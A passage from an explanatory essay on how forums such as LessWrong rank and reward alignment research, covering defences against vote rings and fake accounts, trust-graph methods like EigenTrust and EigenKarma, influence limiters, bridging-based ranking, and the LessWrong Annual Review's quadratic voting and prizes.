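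One LessWrong user thought the labelling rule already did some of this harm, because someone who gets an AI system to do good alignment research must also persuade people to read something they associate with junk. The user preferred to filter posts by quality, and suggested letting users with at least 100 karma stake a kind of credit on machine-written posts and lose it if the posts repeatedly turned out to be bad. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do useful alignment research cheaply enough for this to matter, and that most such work would come from AI companies first. The August result weakens the first part of that reply, at least for failures that benchmarks can measure.

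Keeping out machine-written posts can also hurt beginners. LessWrong has accepted imperfect posts from students partly because feedback helps them improve. A commenter on Raemon's discussion expected machine-written posts to soon match student work, so any quality threshold that let in students would also let in those posts. The commenter suggested a high bar for the main site and a separate channel for students. That would protect readers' time, but experienced researchers might never look at the student channel.

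### What each defence costs

A forum can ignore votes from new accounts. This stops someone from opening accounts and voting with them the same day, but a patient attacker can register a hundred and wait. In the meantime, the forum also ignores votes from honest newcomers, who may be the first to notice a mistake that established users share.

Rate limits restrict how often an account can post. LessWrong's moderators once considered a default of one comment a day and one post a week for new users, with higher limits for people whose contributions received upvotes. Such a limit would make flooding the site harder, but a person with 100 accounts could still post 100 comments a day. It would also slow down honest newcomers. Someone whose first post got five thoughtful criticisms would need five days to answer them separately.

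A forum could cap how much one account can change another's karma, for example at 20 points a month. Bob's eleven accounts could then gain at most 200 karma each per month from one another, so they'd need at least five months to reach 1,000. A user with a 9-point strong vote who downvoted 100 of an opponent's comments would take away 20 points instead of 900. But the cap would also limit honest votes from specialists who read everything a colleague writes, and the colleague might have few other readers who can judge the work.

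Vote audits can catch rings that stay within those limits. They deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the cheats they miss. If a ring earns someone 100 karma and the moderators catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must be worth at least 900 karma, because 0.9 × 100 = 0.1 × 900. Established users have that much karma to lose and new accounts don't, so audits deter the people who can't easily start again. In one Stack Overflow case, a moderator deleted the account of a ring member who had contributed little else. Members with more significant contributions lost the votes and got a strong warning.

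Users also lose some privacy in audits and have to trust moderators not to misuse what they see. LessWrong publishes the posts it rejects, so people can judge those decisions. It can't do the same with votes without revealing how individuals voted.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) offers several more defences, which change how an organisation measures performance. One is to use several measures, so that people can't succeed by raising only one. Manheim warns that this does little if the same trick works on all of them, just as adding exams doesn't help if students cheat on them. On LessWrong, false accounts could inflate both a comment's karma and its agreement score, whereas a rating from an independent expert would be harder to fake. Having more measures also makes it harder for honest authors to know what to aim for.

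Keeping the measure secret makes it harder to game. LessWrong could tell people it rewards useful research without revealing exactly how it combines votes, citations and expert ratings. But people would learn about the measure from who got rewarded, and insiders might tell their friends. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for a measure used once and then changed. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the measure is fair, a serious drawback for a forum that already has trouble explaining who gets invited.

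Randomisation makes gaming less profitable without keeping the rules secret. For example, a forum could announce that experts will judge one in ten high-karma posts, chosen by lottery, and cancel the rewards of any whose karma came from a vote ring. This takes a tenth of the expert time needed to judge every high-karma post. But two people who cheat equally may be treated differently, and Manheim notes that people often see this as unfair. If the lottery also decides how much weight each measure gets, the reward will sometimes depend heavily on less important measures.

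Finally, a forum can settle some of the criteria after people have done the work. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the measure open, such as the weights, because complete freedom would let judges justify whatever they already wanted. Authors have less reason to game a measure if they know that judges may discard it once it has been gamed. But they have to wait longer to learn how they did, and anyone who loses may suspect that the judges chose the weights to favour their friends. The forum could reduce that suspicion by having outsiders choose the weights, or by drawing them at random using a procedure it announced in advance.

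## Weighting votes by who trusts whom

If treating every account the same leaves a forum open to fake accounts, the forum has to start by trusting somebody. It can name a few people whose judgement it trusts, then let their votes decide whose votes count next. This network of who trusts whom is called a trust graph, and the forum can build it from votes people have already cast. In LessWrong's present system, karma from anyone adds to the weight of a user's vote, whereas in a trust graph an upvote counts only as much as the person who cast it is trusted.

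### How EigenTrust works

The standard method is EigenTrust, introduced in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003). It was designed for file-sharing networks, where people download files from strangers' computers and often get fakes. Users rate each download as good or bad. On a forum, upvotes and downvotes can serve as these ratings.

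The software first builds a table C of trust shares. For users *i* and *j*, let sᵢⱼ be the number of times *i* has upvoted *j* minus the number of times *i* has downvoted *j*. The share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j* is

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / (the sum of max(sᵢₖ, 0) over all users *k*)

Suppose Dana has given Emil eight upvotes and two downvotes, and Farah two upvotes. The net counts are 6 and 2, so Emil gets 75% of Dana's trust and Farah gets 25%. Because the shares add up to 100%, Dana can't gain influence just by voting more. But the table loses some information, since a user Dana has downvoted ten times gets zero, the same as someone she has never voted on.

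Next, the forum chooses its starting group and divides the starting trust among its members in a list called *p*. If a user hasn't endorsed anyone else, the forum also uses *p* to divide that user's trust among the starting group.

The scores *t* are then the solution to

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Cᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, so that each user receives trust from everyone who endorsed them, in proportion to the endorsers' own scores. The constant *a* is the fraction of trust that returns to the starting group at every step. The software can solve the equation by starting from *p* and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

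Another way to understand the scores is to imagine a reader who wanders from user to user. At each step, the reader usually moves to someone the current user trusts, choosing in proportion to the trust shares, but with probability *a* jumps back to the starting group. A user's score is the fraction of time the reader spends with them. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way, with links in place of votes.

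### What one careless endorsement can do

Suppose *a* is 0.2, the forum starts by trusting only user A, and A and B give each other all their trust. Then

A = 0.8 × B + 0.2

B = 0.8 × A

which gives A a score of 0.56 and B a score of 0.44. Two other users, X and Y, form a voting ring and also give each other all their trust. Nobody outside the ring trusts them, so they both score zero, however often they upvote each other.

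Now suppose B likes one of X's posts and gives X a tenth of their trust:

| User | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| X | 0 | 0.08 |
| Y | 0 | 0.07 |

The ring now holds about 15% of all trust, although B passes it only about 3% at each step (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.38). Trust that enters the ring circulates between X and Y, and only a fifth of it returns to A at each step, so the ring builds up 1/a, or five times, what B passes it per step. If X had trusted A instead of Y, X would have ended up with a little over 3% and Y with nothing.

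Opening more accounts wouldn't help the ring, because a hundred accounts that trusted only one another would have to share the same 15%. This is a big improvement on ordinary karma, where a hundred accounts have a hundred votes. But the forum then depends heavily on trusted users being careful about whom they endorse.

The forum can reduce the damage by raising *a*. At 0.5, the ring would hold about 3% of all trust. But honest people far from the starting group would also lose trust. People at least three endorsements away from that group can together hold at most 51% of the trust when *a* is 0.2 (0.8³), and at most 12.5% when it is 0.5 (0.5³). On an alignment forum, those people would probably include newcomers and researchers from neighbouring fields.

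### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated file-sharing networks. When 40% of users were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake if people chose their sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Even with no attackers, honest users' mistakes made 5% of downloads fake. EigenTrust's result depended on the starting group, without which the malicious users got much higher scores by vouching for one another.

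A more effective attack used spies. Some attackers shared only good files, so other users trusted them, and they passed that trust to partners who shared only fakes. By supplying about 500 good files, the attackers could get people to download about 5,000 fakes, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker shared a mixture. The forum equivalent is someone who writes good posts and upvotes their friends' bad ones. They may not mean any harm, since many good researchers are generous to their friends.

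The simulations also showed a version of the front-page problem. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted source available, one user ended up supplying nearly everything they could, and chance determined which user it was in each run. Choosing sources at random, in proportion to their trust, fixed this without letting through more fakes. The simulated network also reserved a tenth of its choices for users with no trust at all, so that newcomers could build a reputation. A forum could reserve some front-page places for newcomers too, but someone with thousands of new accounts could fill those places and crowd out the honest newcomers, unless each account took money or effort to create.

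It is doubtful how well this carries over to research. People who download a file can usually tell whether it's a fake, so honest users in the simulation rarely endorsed an attacker who shared only fakes. Honest readers of alignment research, however, may endorse a mistaken argument because they can't see the mistake, and EigenTrust would then spread their error to everyone who relies on them.

### EigenKarma

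LessWrong's developers considered this approach before choosing to weight votes by karma. *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, their 2017 plan for relaunching the site, mentioned an experimental karma system that applied PageRank to votes. One commenter predicted that it would fail because communities are excellent at colluding. Another replied that PageRank had made Google the best search engine despite constant attempts to game it, and that LessWrong would face fewer attackers with weaker incentives. A third argued that all trust should begin with a few accounts named in the site's configuration, even if this seemed unfair, because a fair system would be trivially easy to attack with false accounts.

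In February 2023, *EigenKarma* announced a prototype of the same name, built by volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development. It differs from the LessWrong plan mainly in having no global score. Each user has a personal trust graph based on their own upvotes, which amounts to running the calculation with that user as the whole starting group. In the example above, A would see X and Y with a score of zero until B endorsed X. X would see all the trust in the ring and none for A or B. Members of a ring can raise the scores they see for each other as much as they like without affecting the scores anybody else sees.

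The volunteers hoped that grantmakers would use the system to vet alignment researchers. Funding was growing quickly, and grantmakers had limited time to judge the quality of applicants' technical work. With EigenKarma, a grantmaker could choose a starting group, such as researchers who work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and see which applicants that group trusted, directly or through others. If someone had worked for two years and nobody the group trusted found the work useful, the grantmaker would have a reason to look more closely. Researchers would be able to import their past votes from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum and then adjust them. An early proposal also suggested separate scores for people who seemed worth funding so they could learn and people who had already produced something valuable. The system was not meant to replace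 the grantmaker's own checks.

The system ran as a Discord bot and on a website. The volunteers were testing it with several communities, including Superlinear Prizes and the research group Apart Research, and the lead developer was looking for $75,000 to work on it full-time for a year. They don't appear to have published any results. A LessWrong user who had spent a year meaning to improve EigenKarma later described it as basically abandoned. Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum adopted it. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still presents the underlying algorithm, EigenTrust, among its main models, along with a newer variant.

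### Is an upvote a sign of trust?

EigenKarma treats an upvote for someone's writing as a sign that you trust their votes. Several commenters disliked this. One said that most votes come from people who rarely post, and that he often disagreed with the tastes of authors he enjoyed. The person who announced EigenKarma replied that, in his experience, people who share bad material also tend to produce it. That may be true of social media, but writing a good paper and spotting the flaw in someone else's are different enough skills that the people running a forum would want to check whether good authors also vote well.

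A commenter suggested that when you upvote a post, some trust should also go to everyone who upvoted it before you. Someone who never writes could then gain influence by finding good posts early. But a bot that immediately upvotes every new post would always be early, so the software would need to penalize indiscriminate voting.

Trust in one subject may not carry over to another. A commenter didn't want his upvotes for someone's articles on mathematics to become indirect support for Buddhism. The developers were experimenting with different kinds of upvote, such as one for skill as a programmer and another for skill as a researcher. On a small forum, this would leave few votes of each kind. If a researcher has twelve upvotes from people who know the subject, dividing them among four kinds leaves about three of each.

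Counting upvotes also favours people who post a lot. Suppose you have upvoted 20 of one author's 200 posts and all 5 of another's. You probably trust the second author more, but counting upvotes would give the first a trust score four times as high. Using the percentage of posts upvoted would help, but it would treat an author with 5 upvoted posts out of 5 the same as one with 50 out of 50.

A better method is to add a few artificial posts to each author's record, as Raelifin's proposal did with ratings. With ten extra posts and two extra upvotes, the three authors would score 22/210, 7/15 and 52/60, or about 10%, 47% and 87%, which is a sensible order. However, the software would have to know which posts you had read, or it would count every post you had missed as one you didn't like.

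### Closed circles and well-connected people

The most common worry about EigenKarma was that people would upvote those they agreed with, see more posts from the same circle, and become more confident that they were right. The developers, however, expected people to use the scores mainly to rank posts, which hides less than filtering them out. One supporter pointed out that displaying a score next to a username wouldn't create a bubble. Other supporters thought some separation would be useful, since a community might want to keep out bots or see only what people with technical knowledge recommend.

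That last answer is reasonable for a specialist group that already has good judgement, but it is less reassuring for alignment research, where respected people disagree about which approaches could work at all. If theorists mostly see work that other theorists recommend, they may never read experiments that should change their minds.

Personal scores would also take away a shared picture of what the community values. With ordinary karma, everyone can see that a post has 200 points and knows that others can see it too. When a commenter raised this concern about EigenKarma, the author replied that a forum could show everyone the scores from the moderators' point of view, and that at least one Discord server already did something similar. Moderators could then admit a large group of newcomers without letting them change the site's culture overnight.

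But this brings back a global score, with the moderators as its starting group. Some of the advantages claimed for EigenKarma therefore belong to different versions of it. Readers can each choose whom to trust, or they can all see the same ranking, which requires somebody to choose the starting group for them.

The choice of starting group strongly affects scores. A researcher admired by fifty outsiders scores zero if no chain of endorsements connects the starting group to any of them, while a weaker researcher can get a high score through one friend in the group. Kamvar and colleagues found that members of the starting group rarely had the highest scores, which slightly reduces the worry about favouritism. But their influence comes more from deciding where trust flows first than from their own rank. People with unpopular views could also do badly. In the discussion of LessWrong's plan, one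 user expected that such a system would have given a negative score to an old commenter who argued from evidence but often annoyed people.

Concentrating trust also reduces the benefit of having many voters. Suppose ten users hold 5% of the trust each and 500 others hold 0.1% each. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the number of equal votes that would be as accurate is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

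1 / (10 × 0.05² + 500 × 0.001²) ≈ 39

The 510 weighted voters therefore average out individual errors only as well as 39 equally weighted voters would. Weighting still makes the forum's scores more accurate if the ten most trusted voters are much better judges than the rest, but not if they are merely better known. In practice the ten probably know each other and make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the equivalent number of voters below 39.

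### When grants depend on the graph

Using trust scores to award grants would give people new reasons to vote strategically. One commenter thought EigenKarma put too much weight on upvotes, which take no effort, and would make karma important enough to game. The author replied that gaming it might be harmless, because people can only gain your trust by doing things that you, or people you trust, find valuable.

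This is a good reply if you can recognise valuable work. If you can't, an applicant can win your trust with work that only looks valuable, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve. An easier way to gain trust is to befriend one person near the starting group who gives it freely.

Researchers would also have less freedom to vote honestly. The developers confirmed that someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see something close to that person's list of trusted users. A researcher who hadn't upvoted a colleague's work might then have to explain why, especially if the colleague had just lost a grant. One developer thought the network would have to be voluntary for this reason, and would probably leave out downvotes.

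### Influence earned from accurate ratings

The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, gives influence to people whose past ratings were accurate, regardless of who their friends are. Their paper *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) describes how it works in a system that predicts what a particular person or group, called the target, will think of each item. Whenever someone rates an item, the software records how far that rating moved the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the software can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse.

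Each account starts with a small allowance of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of false accounts the system should withstand and *c* is the most total damage they should be able to do. The system limits how far each rating can move the prediction, so that a wrong rating can't do more harm than the account's allowance plus the good the account has done so far. No account can therefore do more than *c*/*n* of net damage, and *n* false accounts together can't do more than *c*.

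Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, so each account starts with a limit of 0.01. The software predicts a 50% chance that an expert will find a post useful, and it measures its errors by squaring them. A new user is sure the post is good, but the software lets them move the prediction only to about 51%, because the squared error would then rise from 0.25 to 0.26 if the expert disliked the post. If the expert likes the post, the error falls by about 0.01 and the account's limit nearly doubles. After eight correct ratings like this, the user could move a prediction from 50% to 90% with one rating.

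Those first eight ratings are mostly wasted, even when the rater is an excellent judge. Resnick and Sami proved that every system with this kind of protection must discard some good information, because it can't initially distinguish an expert from someone guessing at random. The amount it must discard from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, so doubling the number of false accounts the system can withstand adds only a fixed amount of waste. Protection against an unlimited number of false accounts would require ignoring everyone.

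EigenTrust can withstand any number of accounts in an isolated ring because it relies on the starting group's endorsements. The influence limiter doesn't need those endorsements, so an unknown student who rates accurately can overtake a famous researcher who doesn't. Spies also lose their advantage under the limiter, because good posts earn no voting power and dishonest votes use up any influence that honest votes earned.

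The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. It doesn't cover the influence a misleading rating might have on later voters, which matters on a forum where people copy one another.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people from opposing groups both like. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users write notes correcting or adding context to posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. The core of the published algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

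μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The last term accounts for agreement due to viewpoint. The software uses the ratings to place users and notes along a scale, without data on anyone's politics, and predicts that users will prefer notes on their own side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the software shows a note only if iₙ is high enough.

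Suppose 80 raters belong to one side and 20 to the other, and the software places them at +1 and −1. One note gets votes from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, for a total of 74. Another gets votes from 60% of each group, for a total of 60. A simple count ranks the first note higher. Bridging ranks the second higher because it compares support at the midpoint between the groups, which is 50% for the first note and 60% for the second.

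This would counteract the closed circles that a trust graph can create. It might work well for arguments about strategy, such as whether AI companies should slow down, where there are clear sides and many people feel able to vote. If a criticism of interpretability research wins upvotes from interpretability researchers, that's better evidence than upvotes from people who never liked the field, who are more likely to share the critic's mistakes.

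### When only a few people can judge

On technical posts, the main division may be between specialists and everyone else. Suppose 20 specialists and 180 general readers vote on a difficult result, and 90% of the specialists approve but only 50% of the general readers do. An easy overview gets 75% approval from each group. By a simple count, the overview leads by 75% to 54%. If the software placed the two groups at opposite ends of its scale, bridging would narrow the lead to 75% against 70% by giving the specialists as much total weight as the general readers. That helps, but the overview still wins because bridging treats the specialists as one side of a dispute, even though they may be right.

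It also needs enough ratings to estimate people's viewpoints. A post that only six people can follow won't get enough, and a new idea that one school of researchers understands first wouldn't be rewarded until the others understood it too.

The influence limiter suits technical work better in principle, since it can find the few people whose ratings are useful. But someone qualified has to act as the target. If a panel of experts rated 50 posts a year and a specialist voted on a tenth of them, the specialist would need more than a year and a half to make the eight correct ratings in the example. Voters would also learn to predict the panel's ratings, including its mistakes.

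EigenTrust needs the fewest ratings of the three, because a couple of endorsements from trusted specialists are enough to give a researcher a score. This makes it the most practical choice for a narrow field, provided the starting group is good. A grantmaker who isn't sure that it is could run the calculation from several starting groups with different views, such as interpretability researchers, theorists and people who test deployed models. An applicant who scores well with every group has some of the cross-group approval that bridging measures. One who scores well with only one group may just have friends there, or may be doing work that only that group can appreciate. The grantmaker would have to read the work to find out which.

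## Judging posts a year later

A forum can also improve its judgements by waiting. When a post appears, even an expert may not know whether it contains a serious mistake or whether other researchers will build on it. LessWrong therefore holds an Annual Review every winter, in which users vote again on posts that are roughly one to two years old.

### What readers learn by waiting

Excitement about a post has usually faded after a year or two. The EA Forum borrowed LessWrong's idea of judging posts later for its Decade Review, and *Effective Altruism* quotes LessWrong's reasoning that after a year people are no longer swept up in the news but can still remember how a post affected them. In the review of 2024's posts, one user said a post on procrastination had impressed them a lot when they first read it, but they had never remembered to use it while procrastinating.

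The delay also gives people time to find mistakes. A reviewer who had been working on one of the techniques in a post about human enhancement reported that the post had claimed too early that the technique worked. In another round, an author graded his own predictions about EfficientZero, an AI system that learned Atari games from unusually little play. He had expected other researchers to quickly beat it by at least 25%, but more than a year later nobody had. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* lists his self-review among the most valuable reviews of its year.

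Finally, people can see which posts others have used. One reviewer in that round said he had made everyone he mentored in alignment study a post about how AI could cause a catastrophe without any single system taking over. LessWrong has also published lists of posts ranked by how many later posts link to them, although a post can get many links because people keep correcting it.

A year is still too short to judge much alignment research. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched the review of 2024's posts, a member of the LessWrong team pointed out that even when people can easily repeat a machine-learning experiment, it's unclear how much the result bears on whether AI will kill everyone. Voters in the review may know that many researchers relied on an idea but not whether it was right, and if it was wrong, its popularity made the damage worse.

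### From nomination to the final vote

The review has three stages. For about two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to continue. For the next month, people write reviews, comments that evaluate a post in hindsight. Any post with at least one review goes to a final vote, which lasts another two weeks. The organisers ask reviewers to be specific. For example, voters learn more from a reviewer who sent a post to seven people and reports that it helped them understand something than from one who just calls the post great.

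The team treats the result as strong evidence about which posts belong on its *Best of LessWrong* page, but keeps some editorial discretion. Few of 2024's posts got that far:

| Posts from 2024 | Number | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| With a review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Selected | 50 | 1.0% |

Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, though only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place and wrote six of the 50 winning posts.

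LessWrong published those results on 7 February 2026, and they were the latest on its list of reviews as of June. Every round since 2020 has opened between 1 and 5 December, so the review of 2025's posts should open in December 2026.

### What a vote costs

Strong votes on LessWrong are normally free, but in the review each voter has a budget. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team proposed the rule in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, after thinking about the method for a few hours. A voter has 500 points and can cast several votes for the same post. The first vote for a post costs 1 point, the second costs 2 and the *n*th costs *n*, so the total cost of *V* votes is

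V × (V + 1) / 2

Negative votes cost the same as positive ones. Pace's example was a ballot with votes for three posts:

| Post | Votes | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 36 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 52 |

This is called quadratic voting because the total number of points needed grows roughly with the square of the number of votes. It gives people a reason to show how strongly they feel about each post. A voter who thinks each extra vote for B is worth 8 points will cast the eighth vote, which takes 8 points, but not the ninth. If each extra vote for A is worth 5 points to the same voter, they'll stop at five.

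Other rules for charging points would lose this information. If every vote took 1 point, the voter would spend the whole budget on B. If the *n*th vote took *n*² points, they would buy two votes for each post, because the third would take 9 points. Nobody could then tell which post they preferred. Lalley and Weyl (2018) explained in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic rule makes the number of votes proportional to the strength of the preference.

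That argument assumes each extra vote matters as much as the one before, which isn't quite true when a fixed number of posts can win. A commenter on Pace's proposal noted that once a post is safely above the cut-off, more votes for it don't change the result. Its supporters then have a reason to use their points on other posts, so the most popular posts may score lower than they should. And if too many supporters assume a post is safe, it could fall below the cut-off.

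LessWrong has kept the formula for how many points a vote uses but changed much else about the review. Voters now choose a strength of 1, 4 or 9, which uses 1, 10 or 45 points. If a ballot uses more than 500 points, the software scales its votes down. The first review hid authors' names and put posts in a random order, but the organisers later decided it was more useful to help people sort through the posts, as *The 2023 LessWrong Review* explains. Even when names are hidden, readers often recognise the author once they open a post.

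The biggest change is to whose votes count. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review. More users can vote now, but in the last two reviews the software multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. A vote of strength 9 therefore adds 81 to a post's score if the voter has 10,000 karma and 27 if the voter has 100, though both voters use 45 of their voting points. This keeps newcomers from dominating the result, but it also gives the most influence to people with a lot of karma, even though the review is supposed to correct mistakes in karma scores.

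### Different voters, different winners

In the review of 2020's posts, the winner depended on whose votes were counted. When the organisers counted everyone's votes equally, a post about microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, won by a wide margin. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which forecasts when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, came first among users with at least 1,000 karma. It also came first among Alignment Forum users, by a large margin.

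The count of everyone's votes included high-karma users, so users with less than 1,000 karma must have preferred the microCOVID post by a wider margin than the overall result suggests. The post stayed in first place when the organiser counted each high-karma vote three times. He considered giving both posts extra prize money.

Both groups may have been right, since the microCOVID tool helped people make decisions during a pandemic, while the timelines report mattered more to people planning alignment research. But a forum that wanted to reward alignment research would have given its top prize to a different post depending on which group it asked.

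The rest of the ranking changed much less. The organiser found no major differences in which posts made the top ten, apart from two posts swapping tenth and eleventh place. The previous year's rankings had also been similar for the top 40 to 50. So a forum can make its choice of voters matter less by rewarding the best ten or fifty posts instead of a single winner. The agreement between rankings is only slightly reassuring, because the groups overlap and their members read many of the same posts.

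### Paying reviewers and winners

A careful review can take hours and usually earns the reviewer little recognition. In the review of 2021's posts, Raemon tried to fix this by paying reviewers. He generally paid $50 for a review that explained in some detail why the reviewer liked or disliked a post, and $100 for a good-faith attempt to evaluate it or for important new information. By 23 January 2023 he had awarded $4,425 to just over 30 people, and he awarded a few hundred more in the comments.

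The reviews he highlighted contain useful criticism. One reviewer examined a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and pointed out that its examples described how much computing each project would use but not what the project would achieve. Another questioned a post on ageing that claimed the effects of certain drugs wear off quickly, citing an experiment in which the effects of a single short course of treatment lasted at least seven months.

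But the money bought few thorough reviews. Raemon offered $300 to $1,000 for very comprehensive ones, but the largest prize he had paid by then was $200, and he wrote that nobody had yet produced a particularly in-depth review during that phase. He announced the larger payments only nine days before LessWrong published the voting results, so this isn't a fair test of them.

It's also unclear how many of the shorter reviews people wrote for the money. Two recipients were surprised to be paid, and one of them had forgotten writing anything that counted as a review. But a student without a job, who had given up on writing a review, said the prospect of $100 for a couple of hours' work would change that.

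Paid reviews can also be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the post about computing power, complained that one of the highlighted reviews treated his thought experiment as a prediction that that much computing power would soon exist. Raemon agreed that this was unfair, but said he found the review's close look at the examples useful. Kokotajlo still supported paying the reviewers. A forum that pays for reviews should probably give authors time to answer them before the final vote.

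Raemon also paid prizes for the winning posts. Two posts that stood out in the vote earned $800 each, and posts in the next two groups earned $600 and $400 each. Posts with an honourable mention earned $100 each.

Raemon didn't follow the vote totals exactly. He gave $600 to a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on how difficult alignment is, although it scored lower than the other posts at that level, because he thought it had started some of the field's most important conversations. He also gave an honourable mention to work on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it can't describe the world completely. That work had missed his cut-off, and he admitted that he didn't really understand it. He refused to give a prize to a post about an elephant seal, which came 39th.

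Raemon would have liked to pay more, but money had become scarcer after FTX collapsed. He also wasn't sure how much the prizes mattered to authors, since many already had jobs that gave them time to write. LessWrong lists prizes for the first four reviews but none for the next two. More recently, it has added artwork to the pages of winning posts.

### Too few critics

With only 94 reviewers, many posts reach the final vote without much scrutiny. The organisers extended the discussion stage for 2024's posts and, in *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, asked for more thorough reviews, particularly critical ones, of the likely winners.

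Under the rules, a post with no reviews can't enter the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review to explain why a post is bad also makes it eligible to win. A commenter on the launch post suggested letting reviewers mark their reviews as critical, so that those reviews wouldn't count towards eligibility. Someone else noted that a new review also brings a post back to the front page, where its admirers may see it and vote for it, but they weren't sure this needed fixing.

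Another commenter wanted an "anti-review" to find popular posts that turned out to be wrong. The present process looks for the best posts, so it isn't a good way to find out whether the community has been fooling itself. One reply was that anyone could compare the highest-karma posts with the review's winners. But a popular post can be missing from the winners because people found a mistake in it or because nobody nominated it, and the comparison doesn't show which.

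If a critical review of a winning post earns at least 10 karma, LessWrong displays the first line of that review beside the post. One of the leading posts in an earlier year's review argued for AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. People who skim the list of winners now also see John Wentworth's objection to it. Seeing the objection seems more useful to a later reader than seeing the post ranked slightly lower.

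### Technical posts and broad appeal

From the start, Pace expected people to object that many LessWrong users can't tell which alignment posts are good. He had three answers. He hoped to publish some of the best alignment work in separate books, so it didn't all need to win. Some alignment ideas are also useful for thinking in general, and ordinary users can judge those. Users can also rely on the opinions of researchers they trust, as he did.

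Following a few researchers' opinions is sensible for an individual voter, but it makes the vote total less informative, because people who follow the same researchers also share their mistakes. Voters can also skip posts they don't understand, but then those posts get fewer votes.

Quadratic voting makes this worse for specialist work. Ignoring karma weighting, if ten specialists each give a difficult paper the highest strength, 9, and a hundred general readers each give an easy post a 1, the easy post wins by 100 to 90, even though the specialists spend 450 points and the general readers only 100. It's reasonable to make a small group spend far more points to outvote a large one in an election, but on a research forum the small group may be the only people who can tell whether the work is correct.

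The budget also favours people who read a lot. A user who remembers twenty posts and gives ten of them a 4 and the other ten a 1 spends 110 points for a total strength of 50. Someone who remembers fifty good posts can give each of them a 4, using all 500 points for a total strength of 200. One commenter thought that only very active users could spend their points honestly, and planned to raise some of their own votes to use up the budget.

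### AI posts against everything else

AI posts already do well in the review. Eight of the first ten posts in the nomination results in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* were about AI. One user worried that such results would discourage people from writing about anything else, and that people who visit LessWrong only for AI posts, or only for non-AI posts, had an incentive to vote down the other kind.

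This takes few points because a vote of strength 1 uses only one. With 500 points, someone can give +1 to 250 AI posts and −1 to 250 others, which widens the gap between any of those AI posts and any of the others by two. The same 500 points cover only eleven votes of strength 9. The final vote on 2024's posts had 196 candidates, so a partisan could have voted this way on all of them and had 304 points left.

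The organisers replied that they would probably show AI posts and other posts separately, and might look a little further down the ranking for posts on other subjects if AI posts took most of the top 50. If the two groups compete for different places, voters gain nothing by voting down the other group's posts. But the tactic would still work among AI posts, for example if theorists voted down experimental work.

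Allies can also save points by trading votes. If two people each want a different post to get 8 votes, each can spend 36 points on their own favourite. If they each give 4 votes to each post instead, both posts still get 8 votes, but each person spends only 20 points. A forum could discourage this by giving less weight to votes from people who tend to support the same posts, though this would also reduce the weight of votes from specialists who honestly agree.

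An expert in voting methods who commented on Pace's proposal thought there was about a 50% chance that quadratic voting was a bad idea, because it does little to stop factions from coordinating. But he found it harder than he had expected to suggest something better. In 2019, before AI took up so much of the site, LessWrong's voters were engaged and mostly respected one another, which made the review close to an ideal use for the method. The team now avoids continuously updating the preliminary results, which makes it harder for voters to calculate where a vote would have the most effect.

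### Posts that nobody remembers

The review can correct karma's mistakes only for posts that people nominate, and people are more likely to have read posts with high karma. Of the 4,826 posts from 2024, 4,155 weren't nominated. Some of these were bad and others may have been good posts that dropped out of view on their first evening, but the review can't show which were which.

Early karma can also influence the later votes directly. One reviewer thought the technique in a 2024 post was extremely obvious and normally wouldn't have voted on it, but voted for it partly because its 241 upvotes suggested that other people had needed the advice. That inference is reasonable, but voting on it counts the original voters' opinion a second time.

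The modest correlation between karma and review votes suggests that reviewers don't simply repeat the original votes, at least on posts that reach the review. A forum could give overlooked posts a chance by adding a few dozen randomly chosen posts to the nominations each year and paying people to read them.

### A reward that arrives too late

Authors who won for 2024 waited between 13 and 25 months for the results. A researcher who publishes a first result in March and has to decide by June whether to continue can't use a verdict that arrives two years later. Even if the verdict comes with $800, they can't rely on that money to pay rent.

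Delayed rewards therefore suit people who already have a salary and enough confidence to work without much feedback. The prospect of winning could still encourage them to write something that lasts, and the published list shows newcomers what kind of work has held up. Authors who need a job or a grant sooner have to rely on karma and personal contacts. LessWrong has tried to provide an earlier signal by letting people bet on which posts will do well in the review.

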